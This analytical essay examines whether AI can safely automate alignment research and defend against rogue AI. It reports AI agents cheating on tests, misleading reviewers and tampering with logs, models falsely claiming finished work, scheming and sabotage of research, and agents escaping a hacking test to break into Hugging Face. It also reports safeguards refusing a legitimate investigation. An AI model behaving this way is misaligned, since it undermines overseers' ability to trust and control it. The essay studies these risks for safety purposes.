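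Companies also have commercial reasons to learn how to judge AI work, since they can't automate other sciences without doing so. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, but worries that the solutions might arrive too late. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that people can ultimately measure capabilities research by revenue or chip factory output, but must rely on fallible human judgement to evaluate alignment. If capabilities research is inherently easier to automate, AI labour could widen the gap between capabilities and alignment that people want it to close.

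### When instruction-following spreads

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes two scenarios of this kind. In one, developers train AI agents to follow instructions on tightly limited tasks, the agents turn out to be trustworthy even when given the power to do almost anything, and developers then set them to work on alignment. Ten thousand of these agents running at ten times human speed would do over 8,000 researcher-years of work in a month. However, work that has to happen in sequence would advance by only ten months, which the post acknowledges might matter a great deal.

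The other story requires much less at the start. Suppose an AI reliably follows instructions on research projects that would take a human expert 12 months. Developers ask it to build a system they can trust with 24-month projects, and then ask that system to build one they can trust with other kinds of work, such as diplomacy. The post calls this a "basin of instruction following", because a system that starts close enough to the right behaviour would move closer to it.

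This works only if building the 24-month system is itself a 12-month task. The post suggests two ways for the weaker system to supervise the stronger one. Many copies of the 12-month system could work together to grade a single 24-month project. They could also collect forecasting questions from historical data, withhold the answers from the system in training, and use those answers to grade forecasts that they couldn't have made themselves. But no such answers exist for the most important question, which is what a new system would do if nobody could stop it.

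Commenters raised the circularity objection at once. One wrote that the first story's opening step seems to assume a solution to alignment. Another noted that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. Programmers can automatically check whether Claude altered the tests, but they have no similar way to check whether a change to an AI makes it more obedient or better at evading oversight.

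The author replied that if superintelligences were building Dyson spheres (vast structures that capture the energy of a star) in 2035, nobody would expect people to check the engineering. A slightly weaker superintelligence would check it, and a still weaker system would have overseen that one. The author agreed that people have to align an AI themselves at some point, but said it needn't be much smarter than they are or do much more work than they can evaluate.

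That answer is fair for the starting point if an AI capable of year-long research is still at this modest level. One commenter doubted that it would be, arguing that useful research takes general reasoning, and that a system capable of it can ask itself why it is doing the research and what it could do with more power. The author replies to worries of this kind that such a system would be doing work much like its training, so its habit of following instructions wouldn't have to generalize far.

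A commenter made a different criticism, of the step from one generation to the next, arguing that new capabilities bring new kinds of problem, so solving one may not help with the next. An AI that never invents facts is a better overseer than one that does, but this hardly helps it work out how to stop an AI from flattering people. The commenter also compared alignment to computer security, where programmers patch old holes while new features open others, and the number of holes never approaches zero. If that comparison is right, successive generations may never converge on an AI that can be fully trusted, and people would need fresh insight at every stage.

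### A chain of policemen

In the discussion of Wentworth's Godzilla comparison, one reader objected that sensible versions of these plans start with a Tokyo policeman rather than a monster. The policeman is roughly a normal human whom people can understand. He helps create a slightly more powerful policeman who does what the first one wants, and this continues up to a super-policeman who still does what people want. The process might also stop halfway, if a still-loyal policeman reports that the next one would be a Godzilla and that he doesn't know how to avoid it.

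Wentworth answered by imagining a chain of a hundred creatures that starts with a policeman, who takes orders from the mayor. Each creature is slightly more like Godzilla than the last and tries to control the next. He thought this only added a hundred more things that could go wrong. Someone replied that he should imagine many interlinked chains, which could survive a broken link just as Tokyo survives a few corrupt policemen.

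Some invented numbers help here. Suppose each handover preserves alignment 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All ten handovers in a chain then succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Now suppose a check catches 80 per cent of the failures, and people redo any handover that fails the check. Only about 1 per cent of handovers contain an undetected failure, so the chance of getting through all ten without one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. Longer chains do much worse:

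| Handovers | All succeed, without checks | No undetected failure, with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

People may not know how to redo a failed handover. If they stop for good at the first failure they detect, a ten-step chain finishes safely 60 per cent of the time, stops with a warning 32 per cent, and misses a failure 8 per cent. The warning is valuable only if competitors who haven't had one also stop.

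Wentworth's hundred creatures aren't necessarily worse than ten, because smaller steps may be safer. If halving the size of each step also halves its risk, twenty steps succeed about as often as ten. If halving the size cuts the risk to a quarter, twenty steps succeed about 78 per cent of the time, even without checks. Small steps therefore help bootstrapping if a small gap is disproportionately easier to supervise. The 2025 post takes roughly this view, which the commenter who expects new kinds of problem at each level doesn't share.

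### Whether the checks stay as good

The 90 per cent figure depends on the check working as well on the tenth system as on the first. Suppose instead that it catches 80 per cent of failures at the first handover and 8 percentage points fewer at each later one. The chance of no undetected failure then drops to about 75 per cent, roughly midway between the figures for a consistently good check and for no check. The check catches only 8 per cent of failures at the tenth handover, when a failure would do the most damage.

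Checks on AI may improve. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that AI can take over routine coding and experiments, which would leave people more time for oversight. AI systems also produce detailed logs of their work, and companies can monitor them continuously, which human employees wouldn't accept. Better AI could build better oversight tools and might make fewer mistakes. The 2025 post also predicts that the labour available for oversight will grow along with the systems that need it.

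However, people may get worse at their part of the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews evidence that long use of automated systems harms critical thinking and that overseers find it hard to stay engaged. It also warns of a feedback loop in training. If a tired supervisor approves poor work, and developers train the next system on those approvals, that system learns that poor work is acceptable.

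Developers also have little practical experience with these methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. It also reports no known literature on how human oversight could keep up with the volume of code and experiments that automated research produces. Companies don't publish everything they do, so this is better evidence of what outsiders can verify than of what companies do.

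An undetected failure would also weaken the later checks, because the failed system becomes one of its successor's overseers and may withhold what it finds. The oversight experiments described earlier, by contrast, assumed a loyal overseer.

### What automated researchers can do so far

The most encouraging test comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote up a method before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes. It then received a score and tried again.

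The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour a method had closed, averaged over three to five tests. Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean, which multiplies the results before taking a root. If a method closes 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third, its ordinary average is 60 per cent but its geometric mean is zero. The agents therefore couldn't succeed by doing well on one easy test. They also couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and the evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

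For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly carried over to conversations in which another AI probed the model for bad behaviour. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't generalise. This suggests much of the success came from people choosing a good range of tests.

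Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best methods beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the humans worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas before submitting them. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it overstates how well a typical attempt did. They conclude that people could build the tests, let agents find promising methods, and then refine those methods themselves.

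Another experiment comes close to a real case of one AI model aligning a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 156 on Epoch AI's capability index, wrote training data to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 158. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version reached an alignment score of 65 per cent with only about 2,400 training examples. The version that Anthropic released scored 72 per cent.

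This result is impressive, but the early version had already been trained on some alignment-relevant data, and the score covers only the ten faults that Sonnet was trying to fix. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains last through later reinforcement learning, the stage at which Leike saw problems in earlier models. The two-point gap is also very small, although bootstrapping is supposed to work in small steps.

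Monitoring of the main experiments found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. In eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from cheating. But Opus 4.8 both did the research and judged suspected cheating, so the true rate could be higher if the model overlooks its own cheating. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

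AI agents have done much less well at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and money for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission, and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

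The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled those of the original authors, but they dropped promising ideas after small tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents used less than half their model budget.

An agent tried a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could help. The reviewer called this a huge leap. The same mistake would be especially dangerous in alignment research, where a safety researcher might try a few lie detectors, find nothing, and declare a model honest.

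Other AIs reviewed the drafts, and the agents' own reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any round. It raised many of the same problems as the human experts but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. Kirgis and colleagues think this may mean AI is better at judging research than at doing it, which would help bootstrapping. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

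These results come from only two papers, and the human reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the submissions. A run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. For now, the two studies fit Carlsmith's distinction, in that AI did well when it could check its success against a numerical score and badly when it had to judge success for itself.

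Companies already use AI to help develop new models, without waiting for it to get better at open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues note that in July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but left this out of its 81-page safety and capability report on the new models.

### Work that looks right

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that bootstrapping could end in disaster even if no AI tries to sabotage it. In the plan they examine, copies of one generation of AI work with people to estimate the probability that the next generation is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the new generation, which then helps to assess its successor. They worry that the estimate could be persuasive but wrong.

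Researchers can't safely test whether a powerful system will betray people by putting it in charge of something vital. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how well these predict the system's behaviour in such a role. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw. Suppose a system is initially thought as likely to be safe as not, and each of five experiments is three times as likely to go well if it is safe. If all five go well and are independent, the odds are 243 to 1 that the system is safe, and the risk is about 0.4 per cent. If all five rest on the same doubtful assumption, so that the last four add no information to the first, the odds are only 3 to 1 and the risk is 25 per cent. Researchers who wrongly assumed independence could therefore badly underestimate the risk, even if every experiment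 were correct.

Human researchers make mistakes of this kind too. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find, partly because developers train AI to produce work that people approve of. This training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. AI may also make mistakes that no human would. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the researchers are looking for. And since copies of a model share the same training, they may all make the same error.

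Current models already show some of these habits. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29 per cent of samples. People can catch many of these cases because they know the task was impossible, but in research nobody knows in advance which questions have no answer.

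Science usually recovers from errors because later experiments expose them. Physicists believed for decades that an invisible medium carried light, but gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this kind of correction, because the experiment that exposes the error might be the release of a misaligned system. The relative-capability argument weakens this point somewhat, because if other defences can contain the misaligned system, people can learn from the failure and try again, though they would then be relying on those defences for protection rather than on bootstrapping.

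### Sabotage by the researcher

Carlsmith notes that a misaligned AI doing research might deliberately spoil its work, or withhold good ideas while appearing to do its best. It could also make some fields look harder to automate than they are, so slow progress on alignment might not mean that alignment is difficult. People would have to judge its work more strictly to rule out deliberate flaws as well as accidental ones.

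Carlsmith describes three ways around this. Scheming might not arise in systems of this ability, developers might detect or prevent it, or they might get useful research even from a schemer by accepting only work they can check thoroughly. He finds the last option frightening, but it is the only one that doesn't assume the AI doing the research is at least roughly honest. AI control researchers develop methods meant to work even if an AI tries to subvert them. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that nobody has yet demonstrated a complete case that such methods make it safe to deploy a powerful, possibly misaligned AI.

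Commenters on the 2025 post disagreed about the present evidence. The author argued that current models rarely scheme, and that models which rarely scheme usually report one another. A researcher who had tested OpenAI's models for covert behaviour replied that some of this behaviour was clearly deliberate, even when nobody had given the model a goal, and that training had reduced it but not eliminated it. A low rate of scheming might be tolerable in ordinary office work, but in bootstrapping, one successful act of sabotage could affect every later generation. What matters is therefore the rate at the decisive handover, and a system that understood this could behave well until then.

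### Barak's doubts about an "AI scientist"

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak rejects the plan to build an expert AI researcher, have it solve alignment, and only then deploy powerful AI. He wants people to use AI for safety research and expects it to make researchers much more productive. But because AI abilities improve unevenly and many companies compete, he expects that by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, powerful AI agents will already be working throughout society in roles where they could cause great harm.

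He also doubts that one brilliant idea will make AI safe. He expects safety to need many layers of defence, some of which companies have to build beforehand. An AI that finds security holes would be of little use if companies had no way to send signed updates to the affected machines. Adopting a solution also takes time. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used MD5 in 2020.

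The AI scientist is also exposed to attack, because it has to browse the web, use other people's data and install their software. An attacker can hide instructions in any of these, so even an honest AI scientist could end up helping the attacker without knowing it.

These arguments are strongest against a plan with three separate stages. Gradual bootstrapping doesn't need a long pause before deployment, because each generation of AI can help secure the next while companies deploy both. But it does need a short delay at every handover to check the new system and fix any problems. One commenter on the 2025 post asked why companies with automated researchers wouldn't use them to build smarter AI instead. Barak's proposal to reserve a fixed share of computing power for safety would provide the computing power for the checks, but a company that fears losing its lead could still release the system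 before finishing them.

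## Whether a defender safe enough to trust is strong enough to help

An AI system that passes every safety check may still be unable to stop a dangerous one. Many precautions make an AI safer by removing things a defender may need, such as memory, contact with other systems or the authority to act without permission. For example, a power-grid defender that has to ask an engineer before disconnecting anything is easier to trust but too slow to stop an attack that takes seconds.

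Keeping an AI weak makes it easier to trust but less useful. Pessimists doubt that an AI at any level of strength would be both safe enough and useful enough.

### The search for a weak act that is enough

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that there is no level of capability at which an AI is both safe enough to trust and strong enough to help. He thinks whoever builds the first aligned AGI will have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. The safest kind would be a "pivotal weak act", which an AI could carry out while it was still too limited to be dangerous. He argues that nobody has named one because there are none.

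Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates how much power he thinks a pivotal act takes with the example of tiny machines that melt every GPU (the type of chip that most AI runs on) in the world. He doesn't recommend this, and he calls it a mild overestimate of the power needed. But an AI that could do anything close to it could also kill a great many people, so its developers would have to align it first.

A claim that something doesn't exist is hard to test, and the failure of past suggestions is weak evidence for it unless the search was thorough. Yudkowsky also assumes that a single act has to protect the world. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith replies that a very large number of smaller actions by many people and AI systems could do so, none of them dramatic, which he calls a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". One AI might repair hospital software while another watches for rogue systems and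 a third helps governments check that their rivals are keeping to an agreement. Even ordinary AIs competing for business would help a little, by leaving a rogue AI fewer easy ways to make money.

Yudkowsky could answer that repairing a thousand holes is no use if the attacker finds one that nobody repaired. This objection defeats Carlsmith's proposal only if defenders have to find every hole one at a time.

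### Whether a defender needs an attacker's skills

*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a short post, suggests that an AI that protects people indefinitely from misaligned AI, without itself harming humanity's prospects, usually needs broadly all the capabilities of the systems it defends against. Its author admits to not having argued the case well.

The post compares this with counter-terrorism. Security services must be able to find weak points and shoot people, as terrorists do, but they also need skills that terrorists can do without, such as tracking suspects. Computer security is similar. A criminal hacker can become a good security engineer, and a security engineer could write malware, because attackers and defenders need the same understanding of how the systems work and where they might fail.

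If the thesis is right, a capable defender is dangerous even if nobody gives it a weapon. An AI that can find every security flaw in a hospital's software also has the knowledge needed to break into the hospital's systems. The AI's owners then have to rely on its motives, or on limits to what it can do with that knowledge.

The post allows one important exception. An attacker has to find only one vulnerability, while a defender has to make sure there are none. Searching for them all would be harder, but a defender can sometimes remove a whole category without knowing what it contains. Formally verified software does this for certain kinds of bug, and writing it takes very different skills from hacking. Air filters do something similar for airborne germs, because nobody has to predict which germ an attacker will choose.

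The post concludes that people cannot use weak AI to defend against strong AI. That goes further than its thesis, which allows the defender to be worse than the attacker at each capability. A bank guard has to be able to shoot, but may stop a robber who shoots more accurately. The thesis therefore makes a harmless defender unlikely, except where general countermeasures are available, but it doesn't show that the defender has to match the attacker, or how far behind it can be. The oversight games that Engels and colleagues studied suggest that a defender far behind its opponent usually fails.

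### A range between useful and dangerous

Carlsmith's name for the level that Yudkowsky thinks doesn't exist is the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". AI systems are in this range if they meet two conditions:

1. They are capable enough to radically improve people's ability to build AI safely, to measure its risks, and to hold back its development when necessary, provided that people can get them to do this work.
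2. They have no way to disempower humanity, given the countermeasures people have taken.

The upper end of the range depends on the countermeasures as well as on the AI. If people secure their computers and watch for rogue systems, an AI has to be more capable before it can take over. AI can help with this work too. In this respect, the proposal applies the relative-capability argument to the period when people most need help.

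Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes useful for safety at a capability of 1 and could take over at a capability of 8, three doublings later. If capability doubles every six months, the period between those points lasts 18 months. If AI is speeding up its own development and capability doubles every month, it lasts three months. Countermeasures that raise the capability needed for takeover from 8 to 16 add one doubling, which is six months in the slow case and one month in the fast case.

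This is why Carlsmith gives so much weight to slowing development within the range. He describes two feedback loops, one in which AI helps build more capable AI and another in which safe AI helps people use more capable AI safely. The safety loop has to keep up with the capability loop or restrain it. A pause within the range would let AI do a lot of safety work, while an earlier pause would leave most of that work to people. A later pause would mean working with systems that could already take over.

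He is not sure people will benefit from such a range, and he especially doubts that they will for long. He also sees a problem with saving restraint for the last moment, because companies that have spent years racing may not stop when they said they would, and governments that have practised smaller pauses may be better at a large one.

Another weakness of the model is that it treats capability as a single number. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *AI for AI safety* accepted this as a reasonable simplification for a toy model, but objected that an AI's safety depends on much more than how capable it is. Barak observes in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that current systems perform at anything from middle-school to graduate level, depending on the field. An AI could therefore become dangerous, by learning to break into most of the world's computers, before it could do useful alignment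 research. The designers of narrow defenders hope for the opposite order, in which an AI that is excellent at proofs but knows little about people might be useful long before it is dangerous. Developers can influence the order by choosing what to train first, though hacking and ordinary programming are similar enough that it may be hard to improve one without the other.

As Carlsmith understands it, MIRI's leadership thinks AI labour will remain unhelpful or unsafe until people make radical progress on alignment, which will first require enhancing human intelligence. This would take a long time, so it would probably require a sustained global pause. Carlsmith answers that if AI multiplies the work going into capabilities while alignment still depends on human labour, the world is probably headed for disaster unless people hold capabilities back a great deal. He worries that such restraint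 will be hard to achieve, so he thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI's help before seriously trying to use it. His argument is a strong reason to try, but it doesn't widen the range in which an AI is both safe enough to trust and strong enough to help.

### Loyal defenders that still lose

Even if a company builds a strong, completely loyal AI, that AI may lose to a rogue one, because it has to obey the law if the people it serves do. Otto Barten and Sammy Martin point out in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* that a rogue AI can copy itself onto other people's servers, steal money and blackmail officials. A law-abiding defender can do none of these things. If it works for a private security company, it may have few legal powers outside its clients' own machines. An AI police force would have wider powers, but only in its own country and only after somebody had broken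 the law. An AI army could act abroad, but at the risk of starting a war.

Obeying the law also gives a defender access to public money, staff, official cooperation and people's trust, which a rogue AI has to steal or fake. Governments could pass laws that give defensive AI more freedom. But Barten and Martin note that this freedom could itself be a threat, and that a public that doesn't take the danger of rogue AI seriously may refuse to grant it.

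Even where the law is clear, people may be unwilling to let a defender act. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough to stop out-of-control AGIs. The other options he considers are extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, mounting a massive defence after a first catastrophe, or using friendly AGIs that are not corrigible (they don't accept correction or shutdown from their owners). He thinks people are unlikely to do any of these, partly because responsible developers would be reluctant to use an AGI aggressively.

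Corrigibility makes a defender safer but weaker. A corrigible defender has to wait for orders, and the careful people who built it may be the least willing to give them. Without corrigibility, it could act at once, but nobody could correct it if its developers had made a mistake about its goals.

Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, describes a worse version of the problem, in which alignment mostly works. He expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' instructions. Unless someone uses one to stop others from being built, more and more people will own an AGI that can improve itself. Eventually somebody will tell theirs to hide, secretly build robots and factories, make itself more intelligent and attack when it is ready. Herd thinks that whoever does this first will probably win. More ethical owners will hold back to avoid risking mass destruction, so the winner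 is likely to be one of the worst people who had the chance.

One commenter replied that if the first attack wins so easily, a well-meaning group could make the first move to prevent the danger. Herd answered that the move could succeed and still be very bloody, so decent people might keep putting it off. After further discussion, he came to expect that the first groups with AGI would probably try such a move anyway, and he hoped they would impose a worldwide moratorium with as little force as possible.

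Herd's argument depends heavily on the number of owners. He notes that the world has survived a nuclear stand-off so far, but with only nine nuclear states. Suppose each owner of an AGI has a 1 per cent chance of attacking in any year, independently of the others. The chance of ten years without an attack is 74 per cent with three owners, about 40 per cent with nine and less than 1 per cent with fifty. These are the chances of avoiding any attack, and an attack is fatal only if the attacker wins. Nuclear states have held back partly because they expect retaliation, whereas Herd expects a hidden AGI to become too strong to retaliate against. His conclusion requires that people could hide a project of this size from several other superintelligences, but he offers no evidence that they could.

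In a comment on Barten and Martin's work, Herd wrote that the defences they describe would work against AGI but not really against a superintelligence that can innovate and plan far better than people. He called them a stopgap that would add months to years of safety, and thought they might still be crucial for getting through that period.

### The cost of being six months late

Part of the alignment tax is the extra time developers need to make an AI safe, which could leave aligned AIs months behind misaligned ones. Kokotajlo fears that aligned AIs six months behind would lose. He suggests that the more powerful AI might think of a strategy they had missed or find a way to sabotage their countermeasures. Davidson thinks such a lag is tolerable if both a takeover and the spread of physical defences take years.

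A six-month lead gives a larger capability advantage when AI progresses faster. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Davidson doesn't dispute this, but argues that even an AI 64 times as capable can't do physical work, such as pouring concrete, 64 times as fast.

But slow construction helps the defenders only if it slows the attacker at least as much. Suppose the misaligned AI starts work at once, and the aligned one starts six months later:

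| Work the attacker needs | Work the defenders need | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 years | Defences ready 2½ years early |
| 3 years | 3 years | Defences 6 months late |
| 6 months | 2 years | Defences 2 years late |

The top row might describe an AI that needs factories and robots to survive without people, while the defenders only have to install filters and sensors. The bottom row is closer to an engineered disease, which one laboratory may be able to make but defenders may have to keep out of millions of buildings. Covid vaccines took much longer to deliver than to design. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but most people who wanted a vaccine waited until 2021 or later.

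Davidson is therefore right only about slow takeovers. Defenders also do better if they start before they have an AI as good as the attacker's. Older systems, or people without AI, can install filters, so defenders can finish part of the work before the lag matters. In the middle row, a six-month head start would cancel the delay. Kokotajlo agrees that there is more room to develop and deploy defences if AI arrives later than in *AI 2027*.

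He also challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario that explains what people start building now, where events diverge from *AI 2027*, and why the misaligned AIs still can't take over by 2035. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck on his earlier question of who could build the tools that protect people from persuasion.

### Defences that came before the threat

Yudkowsky's question about why nobody had already built an AI to counter AI-induced psychosis challenges this hope of starting early. He put it, in a comment under Kokotajlo's post, to people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead because AI improves continuously. He added that even Covid had not led governments to shut down gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, let alone invest massively in fast defences.

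The United States had halted federal funding for some of this research in May 2025, about two months before he wrote. But the halt came five years after the pandemic began and affected only one country's funding, so it supports his general complaint more than it refutes it.

Other defences more clearly came before the attacks they guard against. In August 2024, the American standards agency NIST published new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers, even though no existing quantum computer could break the old encryption. Many companies that make synthetic DNA have screened their orders for dangerous sequences since at least 2009, as a precaution against terrorists ordering a virus.

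In both cases, experts could describe the threat precisely well in advance. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 how a quantum computer could break widely used encryption, so cryptographers knew what they had to resist and had thirty years to respond. They also had an agency whose job was to set standards. It is less clear whose job it was to prepare for AI-induced psychosis, or who would have paid for a product to address it.

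Yudkowsky's example refutes the idea that defences automatically appear in time, but not the claim that people can build them early if they know what to expect and somebody is responsible. But a superintelligence might use a method nobody has described, and might do so within months of becoming able to. People could also build a defence in time and not switch it on, a failure Yudkowsky doesn't mention.

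### The attack on Hugging Face from the defenders' side

This happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack, with some safeguards turned off so that the results would show their full ability. Agents running on these models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Hugging Face's own accounts give these dates:

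| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to the agents' unauthorised activity, but they let the test continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
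| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were probably responsible |

Hugging Face therefore caught the attack, and OpenAI found out a week after it had ended. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files their agents had collected. The investigators contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, also notes that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and begun investigating before OpenAI got in touch.

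AI helped with the detection. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company already used a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security data, and a combination of these signals exposed the attack. But *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's later report by the Italian security firm noze, adds that several layers of security produced warnings that nobody put together during the attack. The company took about two days, mostly over a weekend, to cut the agents off. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

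The investigation shows the conflict between safety and usefulness more directly. Hugging Face first asked leading commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the material included real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. noze names the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own computers, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. With GLM-5.2's help, the investigators did in hours what would usually take days.

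The safeguards failed to separate attack from defence because the work looks so similar, which gives some support to the symmetry thesis. But the refusals were a precaution against human misuse, not against misaligned AI, and Hugging Face stresses that it is not arguing against safeguards. Providers could check who their customers are and give approved defenders fewer restrictions, but they would have to do this before an attack, and attackers would try to get approved too.

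According to noze, the agents reached five datasets of answers to hacking exercises, but the company found no changes to the models and software that its users download. The SANS Institute reports that the company still had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the company's conclusion that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". A human attacker could have found the same weaknesses, but would have tried far fewer paths in that time.

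OpenAI uses an automatic review system in its products to look for dangerous actions by AI agents, but it hadn't applied the system to these tests. When the company later ran it on records from the attack, the system flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. OpenAI also found that giving a model the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. This partly answers Yudkowsky, because the defender already existed. But more warnings would have helped only if people had acted on them, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several that they missed or ignored.

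Independent investigators saw only part of this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the June alert, the decision to resume testing and the discovery on 20 July, so OpenAI is the only source for most of its own response.

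Greenblatt counts about 1,200 agents that communicated without permission that week. They found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, including by trying to tamper with logs. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* shows at least one agent judging another's actions malicious and deciding not to take part, but a defender would also have had to warn somebody.

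The investigators used AI to help them read the records, so they faced the circularity objection themselves. In a thread saved by The Code/X Archive, they wrote that they had no strong reason to think these AIs would deliberately sabotage the investigation, but that overseeing AI looked likely to get harder. Their judgement about sabotage was probably reasonable for current models, but it is the one people would find hardest to make about a much more capable model.

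The case refutes the strongest form of the competence objection, that only an AI as powerful as the attacker can help at all. GLM-5.2 was presumably much weaker than OpenAI's unreleased model, and investigators could check its findings against the logs, so nobody had to prove that it was aligned in general. But it did most of its work after people had stopped the attack.

One case is also very weak evidence of how often such defences succeed. Even if it counts as a success, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The sample is biased too, because unnoticed attacks go unreported. These agents were also only trying to get the answers to a test. They were briefly able to change Hugging Face's source code, and a system trying to spread or take control would have had much more reason to do so. One of the investigators, writing on Planned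 Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and added that it might be the last.
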